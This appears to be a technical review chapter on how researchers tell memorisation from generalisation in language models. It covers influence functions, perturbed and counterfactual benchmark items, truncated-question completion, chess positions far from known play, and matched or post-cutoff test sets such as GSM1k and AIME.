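In one example, OLMo 2 solved a counting problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. OLMoTrace found one step of the solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, word for word in the post-training data. But a model that had learned the general formula would write the same line. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the output.

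Finding no match proves little, because the model may have reworded its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks the match into short fragments that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranked first for longer passages.

### What an influence function estimates

Influence functions don't require shared wording. They estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if one document counted slightly more or less in training. The idea comes from the statistics of the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, $L(z, \theta)$ its loss (a measure of error) on a training document $z$, and $f(\theta)$ the logarithm of the probability it gives to the answer. The influence score of $z$ is

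$$I(z) = -\,\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta).$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- $\nabla L(z, \theta)$ is the direction in which changing the parameters would most increase the loss on $z$. Training on $z$ moves them the opposite way, hence the minus sign.
- $H$, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss on all the training data curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks changes that would spoil predictions on other documents and enlarges those that would hardly affect them.
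- $\nabla f(\theta)$ measures how the answer's log-probability responds to the resulting change in the parameters.

With $N$ training documents, $I(z)/N$ estimates the effect of adding another copy of $z$, and $-I(z)/N$ estimates the effect of removing one. Suppose a model has one parameter, fitted to 100 numbers by minimising half the mean squared error, so the parameter equals their mean, 10. If one of the numbers is 20, its gradient is $10 - 20 = -10$ and the Hessian is 1, so adding a second copy should raise the parameter by about $10/100 = 0.1$. The true change is $10/101$, or about 0.099.

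For a network with 7 billion parameters, the Hessian has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries, far too many to compute or invert. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible with an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and builds the layer's matrix from two much smaller ones. It also leaves out the attention parameters. The method still needs a gradient for every document, and ranking a whole training set for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining, so researchers rank only a sample.

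### Larger models draw on less literal matches

Grosse and colleagues applied the method to four language models with between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. For a school problem about a girl who sells clips to her friends, an influential text for the smallest model was a legal document about the clips on an elevator cable. The largest model's top texts included a worked trigonometry problem and a passage that calculates how many friends people have on average. For a standard search algorithm with meaningless variable names, the smallest model's influential text repeated the letters A, B and C, while one of the largest model's was the same algorithm in another programming language. English texts also had more influence on Korean and Turkish versions of a question in larger models.

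These are selected examples, some from slightly below the top of the ranking, but the trend was consistent. This trend is evidence against the idea that large models depend on literal matches, but it doesn't rule out instance-based generalisation, because a larger model could be comparing stored examples by a more abstract measure of similarity.

Grosse and colleagues also found that influence was spread over many training texts, and concluded that typical answers don't come from copying a handful of them. To check that their method could detect copying, they tested it on six famous passages that the model could complete. The most influential texts always contained the passage.

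The size of the scores was a much less reliable guide than their ranking. A score of 1 means that another copy of the text would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. The top text for three sentences from the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452, but the top text for the opening of *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009, about the same per word of the answer as the passage on friends scored for the clips problem. A much-quoted line has so many copies in the training data that one more makes little difference, so an answer can be pure recall even when each document has little influence on it.

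### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to compare how models answer factual questions with how they solve simple mathematics. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. They sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, from across all of pretraining.

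The researchers ranked all 5 million documents by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. Each model got half the factual questions right. Twenty of the reasoning questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. The other 20 were two-step calculations such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model and equations such as 5x + 21 = 91 for the larger one. The researchers chose types of problem on which the model was at least 80% accurate when it wrote out its steps. They scored each document's influence on the whole written answer, including the steps, and divided by the answer's information content to compare answers of different lengths.

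They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question. They found the answer to 55% of the factual questions with the 7B model and 30% with the 35B model. For reasoning questions, they found a full answer twice with the 7B model and never with the 35B model. When they asked for the tallest mountain and its height, documents containing the answer ranked first, fourth, sixth and seventh. The first was a trivia list that included almost the same question.

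Documents that influenced the answer to one reasoning question also tended to influence answers to others of the same type. For every pair of questions, Ruis and colleagues calculated the correlation between the influence scores of all 5 million documents. In the 7B model, the correlation averaged 0.32 for pairs of slope questions and 0.06 for pairs of factual questions. Documents that explained how to calculate a slope, in mathematics or in code, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B model. One contained a JavaScript function that calculates the equation of a line from two points.

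Ruis and colleagues found that the same documents helped the models with questions that used many different numbers, and that many of these documents described the method. They conclude that the models had learned procedures from them. If the models had looked up stored solutions, documents with the right numbers should have mattered most, each for only a few questions.

### Other explanations of shared influence

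Part of the correlation comes from the format of the answers. Two slope answers by the 35B model that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89. Two by the 7B model with the same numerical answer but different line breaks had a correlation of 0.55. Ruis and colleagues also used control questions that needed no reasoning, such as one that states that there are 21 children on a bus and then asks how many there are. Pairs of these had correlations of up to 0.38. The researchers concluded that superficial features mostly explain the correlations between linear equations.

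In the 35B model, 138 of the 190 pairs of slope questions had a correlation above 0.30, which was the highest correlation between any slope question and a question of another kind. However, most of a slope answer consists of stock phrases from textbook solutions. A document that makes "change in y" more probable will score highly on every slope question, even if it has no effect on the arithmetic. Scoring only the tokens that contain calculated numbers would show whether the same documents also help the model get those numbers right.

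Many worked examples of one type could produce the same pattern without the model learning a general procedure. Suppose a model answered slope questions by averaging over 500 stored solutions. Those 500 would be more similar to every slope question than anything else in the data, so they would influence all the answers and the correlations would be high. A researcher could test for this by checking whether worked examples with numbers similar to the question's have more influence than those with different numbers. General formulas and code are harder to explain by averaging, because a function that contains no particular numbers has no stored answer to contribute, so they are the study's best evidence for a learned procedure.

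The search for answers was also stricter for reasoning questions, because a full answer required every step. Answers to individual steps turned up more often. For the 7B model, the researchers found 43 documents containing the answer to a step, and nine of these were in the top 0.02% of the ranking, compared with 35 of the 73 documents containing the answer to a factual question. For the 35B model, the figures were 4 of 7 for steps and 15 of 17 for factual questions. Documents with factual answers still ranked highly more often, but the gap is smaller than the one between 55% and almost never. Following the procedure also involves recalling facts such as 7 − 4 = 3.

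Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the documents that mattered most for reasoning may have been too rare to appear in their sample. If a near-duplicate occurred ten times in a trillion tokens, a sample of 2.5 billion would have a 2.5% chance of containing a copy. They consider this explanation unlikely for such simple arithmetic. It is also doubtful for slopes. There are 100 million ways to choose two points with whole-number coordinates below 100, so stored copies of whole problems could hardly account for 80% accuracy.

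That argument depends on the tasks being simple and easy to vary. It doesn't apply to benchmarks of programming exercises or competition problems, where there are far fewer standard problems and the web contains solutions to many of them. The study also didn't cover the fine-tuning data, although the answers came from fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning data often contain many worked solutions, and in Olmo 3 the copied ZebraLogic puzzles came from post-training.

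### Do the scores predict retraining?

The formula assumes that training has reached a single best setting of the parameters. Training of large networks stops before that point, and many different settings would fit the data about equally well, so the Hessian may have no inverse. Researchers fix this by changing the matrix slightly, which also changes what the score estimates. According to Grosse and colleagues, the score then approximates the effect of training the finished model a little more on one document while keeping its parameters and other predictions close to where they were. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) also interprets the score as a response to giving a document more weight, rather than a direct prediction of the result of retraining without it.

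Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits. Learning a general rule, rather than storing cases, may well involve such a reorganisation. The documents that first led a model to a general method of addition could then have almost no influence on the finished model, because it would keep the method without them.

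Ruis and colleagues checked their influence scores by retraining, but only on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a 7B model on 8,000 examples from the reading benchmark DROP and tested it on 50 questions. They then removed the examples with the highest scores for those questions and repeated the fine-tuning five times. Removing 2,000 examples lowered average accuracy to 38%, compared with 57% when the examples were removed at random. Choosing the examples with a simpler method, which compares gradients without using the Hessian, lowered it to 43%. These results show that the scores identified examples that mattered as a group, but not that they correctly rank individual pretraining documents for a single answer.

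In the study, scores from the 7B and 35B models had an average correlation of only 0.02 across 36 questions that both models answered, although both were trained on the same data. Ruis and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger model relies on different documents. Noise could also explain much of the low correlation, so there is reason to be cautious about the scores.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on pretraining data. They trained pairs of small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, one on all the data and one without the sentences relevant to particular facts or points of grammar. They then took the test items that the full model got right and the filtered one got wrong, and checked whether influence functions could find the removed sentences. For one grammatical construction, up to 86% of the sentences ranked in the top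 ten for influence contained it. For facts, at most 35% mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Paris and France. With the Wikipedia-trained model and a method closely related to EK-FAC, about two thirds mentioned only one. Some of those may still have helped the model answer, since the researchers had also removed sentences that mentioned only one name if that name was rare.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that attribution methods can miss most of the documents stating a fact when many state it in different words, which bears directly on memorisation. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents stated each one. When one document stated a fact, EK-FAC ranked it first 70% of the time. When 50 differently worded documents stated it, only 45% of them were in EK-FAC's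 top 50. On the same two measures, TRAK, another well-known method, fell from about 90% to below 10%.

Yu and colleagues trace part of the problem to the usual loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. They compare it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, whose gradient points in the same direction but doesn't vanish when the model is confident:

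$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\;\nabla\!\left(-\log \frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

When a model gives a token probability $p = 0.99$, the gradient of the log-probability is only 1% of the gradient of the log-odds. With the usual log-probability gradient, the words a model has learned best therefore contribute least to a document's score, and averaging over the whole document dilutes the remaining signal. Switching to the log-odds and counting only the highest-scoring tokens found 35 to 72 percentage points more of the correct documents. On a separate benchmark of facts, the log-odds alone made the scores up to 4.9 times better at identifying documents whose removal changed the model when it was retrained without them.

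Statements such as "5 − 3 = 2" are common and easy to predict, so the documents that contain them could score low even if the model had memorised the fact from them. This may help explain why Ruis and colleagues seldom found the answers to reasoning steps near the top of their rankings. It can't be the whole explanation, because the height of Mount Everest is also widely repeated and the documents that contain it ranked very high. Repeating their study with the corrected scores would help show how much of the result this explains.

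For now, influence scores are more useful for choosing which documents to test than for deciding whether a model memorised them. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses a follow-up test that needs little compute to measure how much the top-ranked documents, as a group, add to the probability of an output. It then checks this measure by retraining from scratch without those documents. To test the memorisation hypothesis, a researcher would also need to measure whether the answer itself changes, because the model may still answer correctly after a small fall in the answer's probability.

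## Altering the questions when the training data are closed

To calculate influence scores, researchers need a model's parameters and at least a sample of its training data. Most leading commercial models come with neither, so outsiders can only change the questions and see how the answers change. If a model is right because it stored a near-copy of a question, its accuracy should fall when researchers change the question so that the stored answer is wrong.

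The table shows some common changes to an invented question: "Mia buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5. How many does she have left?" The answer is 19.

| Change | Altered item | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | Omar buys 7 boxes of 8 pens and gives away 9. How many does he have left? | 47 |
| New wording | After buying four six-packs of pencils, Mia hands out five. What is left? | 19 |
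| Irrelevant clause | Mia buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils, 3 of them slightly short, and gives away 5. How many does she have left? | 19 |
| Changed number base | The original, with every number (including the answer) in base nine | 21 |
| Redefined operators | The original, where $a \times b$ means $2a + b$ and $a - b$ means $a + 2b$ | 24 |
| Truncation | Mia buys 4 boxes of 6 | None |

A fall in accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the new question may be harder, longer or less clear than the old one. The wrong answers can be more informative. If the numbers or rules have changed, a model that recalls the original answer will still give 19, whereas a model that fails only because the new question is harder is unlikely to. This check doesn't work when the question is only reworded or given an irrelevant clause, because 19 is still correct.

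### New names, numbers and wording

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of GSM8K's test questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They kept the numbers close to the original ranges and added conditions, such as divisibility, so that the answers stayed whole numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 test sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models on them.

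For 21 of the 25 models, accuracy on the original questions was towards the high end of the results on the altered sets. New numbers lowered accuracy more than new names did. The drop on the altered questions was clear for models such as Gemma2-9B and Phi-3.5-mini but negligible for GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B. This difference between models is the most useful result because they all answered the same questions. If the new versions were much harder, a small model like Llama 3 8B should have done worse on them too. Contamination is therefore a plausible explanation for the clear drops in the other models.

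Mirzadeh and colleagues also took the variation in scores between the altered sets as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9B's best set was more than 12 points above its worst, and for Phi-3.5-mini the gap was about 15 points. But occasional errors are enough to explain this variation. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, its scores on sets of 100 questions have a standard deviation of 4 points, so its best of 50 sets would typically beat its worst by about 18 points.

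Accuracy fell by up to 65% when problems included an extra clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. Verbatim recall can't explain this drop, because the original answer was still correct. The models may have learned to use every number in a problem from school problems, where nearly every number matters. They could learn this without storing any particular problem.

Rewording can also change a question's meaning. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, had GPT-4o rewrite 100 MMLU questions and tested six models on them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on paraphrases, and to 54.5% when the questions described their subjects indirectly instead of naming them. GPT-4o gained 9 points on the paraphrases it had written and was the only model not to do worse on the indirect versions. The paper gives two different averages for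 the original questions, 61.5% and 66.0%, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### Knights and knaves

A small change to a logic puzzle can reverse the answer and leave the difficulty about the same. In one type, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. Suppose Oliver says, "I am a knight and Jacob is a knave", and Jacob says, "We are both knights or both knaves." The only consistent solution is that Oliver is a knight and Jacob is a knave. If Oliver instead says, "Jacob and I are both knights", both are knights.

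Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, altered puzzles in this way, changing either part of a statement or the whole of it. They summarised the results in a memorisation score,

$$\text{score} = \text{Acc} \times (1 - \text{CR}),$$

where Acc is the share of original puzzles that the model solves, and CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after the change. A model that solves 90% of the originals and keeps 60% of its successes scores $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$. The score is high only if the model solves many originals and then fails on altered versions of them.

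Random mistakes raise this score too. A model that has memorised none of the puzzles but has a 70% chance of solving each one would score $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. A researcher should therefore compare the score on puzzles the model may have seen in training with the score on new ones.

When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned models on the puzzles, the models learned to solve nearly all the training puzzles but often failed on slightly altered versions, which is good evidence of memorisation. As the models memorised more, they also got better at reasoning through puzzles they had never seen, so a high memorisation score on some items doesn't mean that a model can solve puzzles only from memory.

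### Changing the rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, created what they call "counterfactual" tasks by keeping the type of task and changing one of its rules. In base nine, for example, the digits run from 0 to 8, so 25 + 36 is 62 instead of 61. A model with a general method of addition should be able to adapt it, whereas a model relying on stored base-ten sums would give the wrong answer.

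A model could also fail because it hasn't understood the new rule. The researchers therefore added a comprehension check, an easier question that requires the same rule. For base nine, they asked which number comes next. After 18, for example, the answer is 20. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on four of the 11 tasks when prompted to think step by step.

| Task | Changed rule | Usual rule (%) | Changed rule (%) | Comprehension check (%) |
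|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base nine | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap starting squares | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100 |
| Predicting what a Python program outputs | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Drawing logical conclusions | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |

These scores date from 2023 and don't show what current models can do. The method is still useful, and the chess task is its best example because checking moves against the rules takes the same steps wherever the knights start. GPT-4 could locate the pieces but scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing. It probably relied heavily on its familiarity with normal openings.

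Base 9 is arguably harder than base 10, since sums have more digits on average. Comparing unusual bases with each other avoids most of this problem. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 82.3% of sums right in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9, although the two are about equally difficult. It also did better in base 16, which needs six extra digits, than in base 11, which needs one. Bases 8 and 16 are common in computing, so familiarity explains these results much better than difficulty does.

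Familiarity can help a model even if it hasn't memorised the sums. GPT-4 got 83.4% of four-digit sums right in base ten, but there are 81 million such pairs of numbers, far too many for it to have done this by recalling whole sums. More likely, it had a method that it carried out reliably in base ten and poorly in other bases. One worked example in the prompt raised its accuracy in base eight from 60.2% to 97.3%, and 16 examples raised its accuracy in base nine from 38.6% to 88.4%. GPT-3.5 scored under 10% in base nine in this study, yet it did very well on base-nine sums after Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it. A drop in accuracy when the rule changes may therefore reflect a lack of practice that the model can quickly make up.

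Redefining the operators goes further, because the researcher can invent a new rule for every item. In *Structural Chain-of-Thought*, Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues (2026) kept the text of GSM8K problems but redefined each of the four arithmetic operators as a different weighted sum of its two numbers. They gave the new definitions in the prompt. Any answer recalled from the original problem was now wrong. After training on problems of this kind, the best of their small models, with 4 billion parameters, solved 44% of the test problems.

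That figure doesn't measure how much the model had memorised, since every operation now takes several calculations. To separate memorisation from the added difficulty, a researcher could redefine the operators in newly written problems as well and compare the results.

Senatorov and colleagues also found that a test for contamination can fail on altered problems. The test flags an item as memorised if its text becomes less probable when other items from the same benchmark are placed before it. In the four models they trained, it flagged between 21% and 78% of GSM8K items but none of the altered ones, even though the altered items contain the original word problems. The altered items share operator definitions, so each may have made the others easier to predict, which would hide any memory of the text.

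### Completing a truncated question

A researcher can also give the model only the beginning of a question and let it continue. It doesn't matter that this makes the task harder, because the aim is to see whether the model reproduces text it could hardly guess.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, used this test on Qwen2.5, a family of models whose parameters are public but whose training data are not. One question in MATH-500, 500 problems from the MATH test set, is how many whole numbers $n$ above 1 make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power. Given only the first 40% of the question, which doesn't include $2^{24}$, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest word for word, worked through a solution and gave the correct answer, 7. Given the same text, Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question.

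The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics. AIME 2025 and the version of LiveMathBench used here appeared after the model's release.

| Test | Correct with full question (%) | Rest reproduced exactly from first 60% (%) | Correct from first 60% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 72.2 | 54.6 | 53.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
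| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 7.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

The two AIME contests are the best-matched pair because the model found them about equally hard. With full questions, it solved 4 of 30 problems from 2024 and 5 of 30 from 2025. With truncated questions, it still solved four from 2024 but none from 2025. These numbers are small, but the MATH-500 results leave little doubt that the model had stored many of that test's questions. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced the missing text of only 3.8% of the MATH-500 questions.

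Llama's accuracy is a less useful comparison. The researchers contrast its 2.4% on truncated MATH-500 questions with Qwen's 53.6%, but Llama solved only 1.6% of the full questions in the same set-up. The instruction-tuned version of Llama solved 43.6% of the full questions and 15.0% of the truncated ones.

We also can't tell from these results how much of Qwen's 72.2% came from memory. In the example above, the model first completed the question and then solved it, which requires memory of the question but not of the answer. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B had recalled 54.6% of the questions and solved them at its usual rate, it would have got about 39% right, but it got 53.6%. The difference could come from stored solutions. However, the recalled questions may also have been easier than average, and some inexact completions may have kept the question's meaning.

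A model's failure to complete questions doesn't rule out contamination, especially if the model was trained for chat. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, the base version of Qwen3-14B completed 43.6% of the questions exactly, but the version with further training completed only 7.4%. The further training probably changed how the model continues a fragment without erasing what it had stored. Most closed models are available only with such training.

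Wu, Zhang and colleagues also used contamination to explain why reinforcement learning with random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement on new arithmetic problems. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, later found that random rewards improved other models' scores on synthetic problems, so contamination cannot explain all such gains. Their finding doesn't affect the evidence from truncated questions.

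Reddy and Karmakar tried a similar test on 513 MMLU questions, hiding either a wrong answer option or a word of the question and asking the model to restore it. They flagged 72.5% of questions as memorised on average. This figure is far too high because their baseline was picking words at random. A missing word is often easy to guess from the rest of its sentence, and a wrong option can be too if, for example, the other options are 10, 20 and 30. A fair baseline would be the success rate on new questions of the same kind.

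### Chess positions far from known play

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) compared three groups of 500 chess positions at increasing distances from known play, rather than changing individual items. Each position in the familiar group had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games by strong players. For the intermediate group, the researchers played ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any position found in the database. For the unfamiliar group, they placed the two kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Each model received a position as text and had to recommend a move.

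The table shows how often the move was illegal. The GPT-5 figures use a second notation in which models also had to write each move.

| Model and setting | Familiar (%) | Intermediate (%) | Unfamiliar (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest reasoning setting | 0.2 | 8.2 | 51.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest reasoning setting | 2.2 | 17.0 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0 | 21.0 | 65.0 |
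| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0 | 0 | 12.4 |

Pleiss and colleagues regard illegal moves as their strongest evidence that models fail to generalise, because the rules are the same in every position. That is a good reason to measure legality, but legal moves are also harder to find in the unfamiliar positions because the player to move is more often in check. A player in check may only make moves that end the check. This applied to 54% of the unfamiliar positions, compared with 0.4% of the familiar ones. Positions with a check accounted for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves in the unfamiliar group, depending on the model. Among positions without a check, illegal moves still became more common from the intermediate to the unfamiliar group, but by less. For GPT-4o, they rose from 32.7% to 51.7%.

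Another problem with the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is that its answers reached the length limit in 200 of the 500 unfamiliar positions. The researchers counted these cut-off answers as illegal if they contained no legal move. Leaving out all 200 lowers its illegal-answer rate from 72.0% to 54.3%.

The researchers suggest that step-by-step reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation, because each additional token of reasoning brought a smaller relative improvement in unfamiliar positions. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's results. With moderate reasoning, it made an illegal move in only 0.9% of unfamiliar positions without a check. It can't have stored these randomly generated positions, so it must have been applying the rules of movement, although it was much less reliable when dealing with checks.

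The quality of the moves is harder to interpret. Models chose worse moves in unfamiliar positions, but people might too, and a single mistake can do more damage when the pieces are on random squares. Pleiss and colleagues treat this evidence as weaker for the same reason.

### Estimating the effect of difficulty

Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 75% when a researcher alters an old benchmark. To find out how much of this comes from added difficulty, the researcher can make the same kind of change to questions written after the model's training. If $A$ is accuracy, the part of the drop specific to old questions is

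$$(A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{old, altered}}) - (A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{new, altered}}).$$

If accuracy falls from 86% on the old questions to 74% on the new ones, the result is $15 - 12 = 3$ points, and most of the 15-point drop would have come from changing the questions. The comparison is fair only if the new questions match the old ones in type and difficulty, which takes careful work.

A human baseline uses the same calculation but replaces the model's drop on new questions with people's drop. Neither Wu, Qiu and colleagues nor Pleiss and colleagues ran one. Wu, Qiu and colleagues expect that people could adapt to the changed rules if they had enough time. Pleiss and colleagues cite an experiment in which chess players identified checks on boards with either normal symbols or unfamiliar letters. The letters slowed them down, but both experts and novices made errors less than 1% of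 the time. That task was much simpler than finding a legal move on a crowded board. A useful baseline would give people the same altered items, with and without a time limit, because a model that reasons at length is more like a person without one.

People are a less reliable guide to which changes are difficult for a model. A person hardly notices a change of names, but it may split the text into unusual tokens, and a model may handle base 16 better than most people do. New questions are therefore usually the better control, and a human baseline is most useful for checking that the altered questions are clear and have the intended answer.

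### When accuracy does not drop

If accuracy stays the same after the numbers change, the model isn't just repeating stored answers, but it may still be relying on stored examples. For example, it might have stored the worked solution $4 \times 6 - 5 = 19$ for the problem about Mia. Given the problem about Omar, it could find that solution, replace the three numbers and get $7 \times 8 - 9 = 47$. A model that did this would solve every version made from the template but could fail on a problem with a different structure. In the kernel formula, its similarity measure would ignore names and numbers, so all versions of the problem would have the same nearest neighbours.

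A model can sometimes take a similar shortcut when the rules are changed. In one logic problem, Wu, Qiu and colleagues replace "dogs" with "headphones" to make the premises false. A model could change the word back, recall the original problem and give its answer. The researchers suspect this is one reason why the drop in performance on logic problems was fairly small.

The altered versions may also be in the training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates and generated questions in 2024, so later models may have trained on them. The web also contains many school problems that differ only in names and numbers. A researcher can avoid exact copies by generating new versions and keeping them private, but the training data may still contain other problems of the same form.

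A better test of instance-based generalisation is to change the question so that the most similar stored examples lead to the wrong answer. The Hubble experiments did this with paired WinoGrande sentences, but the researchers knew which sentence of each pair the model had trained on. With a closed model, investigators have to guess which examples it stored. If they guess wrong, they can learn little from a correct answer about whether the model used other stored examples.

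## Using problems whose answers were not in the training data

Investigators who can't see a model's training data can still test for memorisation by using problems whose answers the data can't contain. They can write new questions to match an old benchmark, collect questions published after the model's training cutoff, or pick unsolved research problems. A correct answer to any of these can't be verbatim recall. How much else it rules out depends on how closely the problem resembles old ones with known solutions.

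### A new test matched to an old one

The best-known matched test is GSM1k, which Zhang, Da and colleagues modelled on GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They showed writers three GSM8K problems that take the same number of steps to solve and asked for a new problem that takes that many steps. The writers did not use language models. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the answers differed. They also dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained.

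A lower score on the new test is evidence of memorisation only if the new problems are no harder, so the researchers ran three checks:

- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and asked them to find the odd one out. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k.
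- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predate GSM8K, did about equally well on both tests.

The last two checks are weak. The difference between 4.07 and 4.36 has a standard error of about 0.4, so GSM1k could be somewhat easier or slightly harder. The two old models could solve very few problems of this kind, so their scores on the two sets could not differ much. Some newer models, including several Claude models, did slightly better on GSM1k than on GSM8K, which is better evidence that GSM1k is no harder.

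The largest drops were about 8 percentage points. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k at almost every size, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. The leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models of early 2024 showed little or no drop. With tests of this size, the difference between two scores near 80% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could easily produce a drop of 2 points but is very unlikely to produce one of 8.

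Even the models with large drops solved many new problems. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of GSM1k. Having seen particular test items therefore explains only a small part of its GSM8K score.

However, a matched test can't rule out instance-based generalisation, because its writers deliberately made the new problems resemble the old ones. GSM8K also has thousands of public training problems, and the researchers put five of them in every prompt. A model that found the most similar stored problem and adapted its solution could do equally well on both tests. So could a model that generalised shallowly, by learning only how GSM8K-style problems work.

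### Does a drop come from memorised test items?

If the drops came from memorised items, the models with the largest drops should also find GSM8K's text the most predictable. Zhang and colleagues measured this with the average log-probability per character of the test items,

$$\frac{1}{c} \sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}),$$

where $c$ is the number of characters. Dividing by characters instead of tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split text differently. The rank correlation between this measure and the size of the drop was 0.36 ($p = 0.03$). Each additional point of drop went with an increase of 0.012 per character, enough to make a 200-character text about 11 times as probable.

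The correlation is modest, with exceptions in both directions. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops, although it predicted GSM8K's text relatively poorly. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution. Those scores may have passed on information about how to solve GSM8K problems without showing it the text. The Llemma models predicted the text well but had hardly any drop, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K items in their public training data.

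Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination is only part of the explanation. Developers may also have collected training data that resembled the benchmark, or released whichever version of a model scored best on it. Either would raise GSM8K scores even if no test items were in the training data.

A matched test is also useful only until its problems enter the training data. The researchers kept GSM1k private at first but promised to publish it by June 2025, so later models may have trained on it.

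### Problems published after the training data end

Contests supply new problems every year, so researchers don't have to write a matched test. They can sort the problems by date and compare a model's accuracy on those published before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. A drop in accuracy at the cutoff suggests that the model benefited from having seen the older problems, but the newer ones might simply be harder.

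A second model with a later cutoff can serve as a control. Suppose the early model's accuracy falls from 80% on problems from before both cutoffs to 60% on problems published between them. The late model could have trained on both groups, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 85%. The part of the drop that coincides with the early model's cutoff is

$$(80 - 60) - (90 - 85) = 15 \text{ points}.$$

This assumes that harder problems would lower both models' accuracy equally, which is doubtful if one model is much stronger.

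Contests also have few problems; AIME has only 30 a year. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had memorised the text of some 2024 AIME problems, but its accuracy on AIME did not reveal this.

Stronger models have done well on problems too new to have been in their training data. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That September, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the ICPC, a university programming contest. Results were still uneven in February 2026, when mathematicians gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level problems with AI. Howlett (2026), in *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, took the outcome as a sign that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. Within months, AI models were solving much harder problems.

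A new date doesn't guarantee a new problem. The first problem of AIME 2025 asks for the sum of all bases $b > 9$ in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine learning researcher, searched the web soon after the contest and found an old question on Quora that asks in which bases $b + 7$ divides $9b + 7$. The two are the same problem, because 17 in base $b$ means $b + 7$ and 97 means $9b + 7$. The solution to both takes one line:

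$$9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) - 56,$$

so $b + 7$ must divide 56, which leaves $b = 21$ and $b = 49$, with a sum of 70. A model that had stored an answer to the Quora question would need only to translate the notation and add two numbers.

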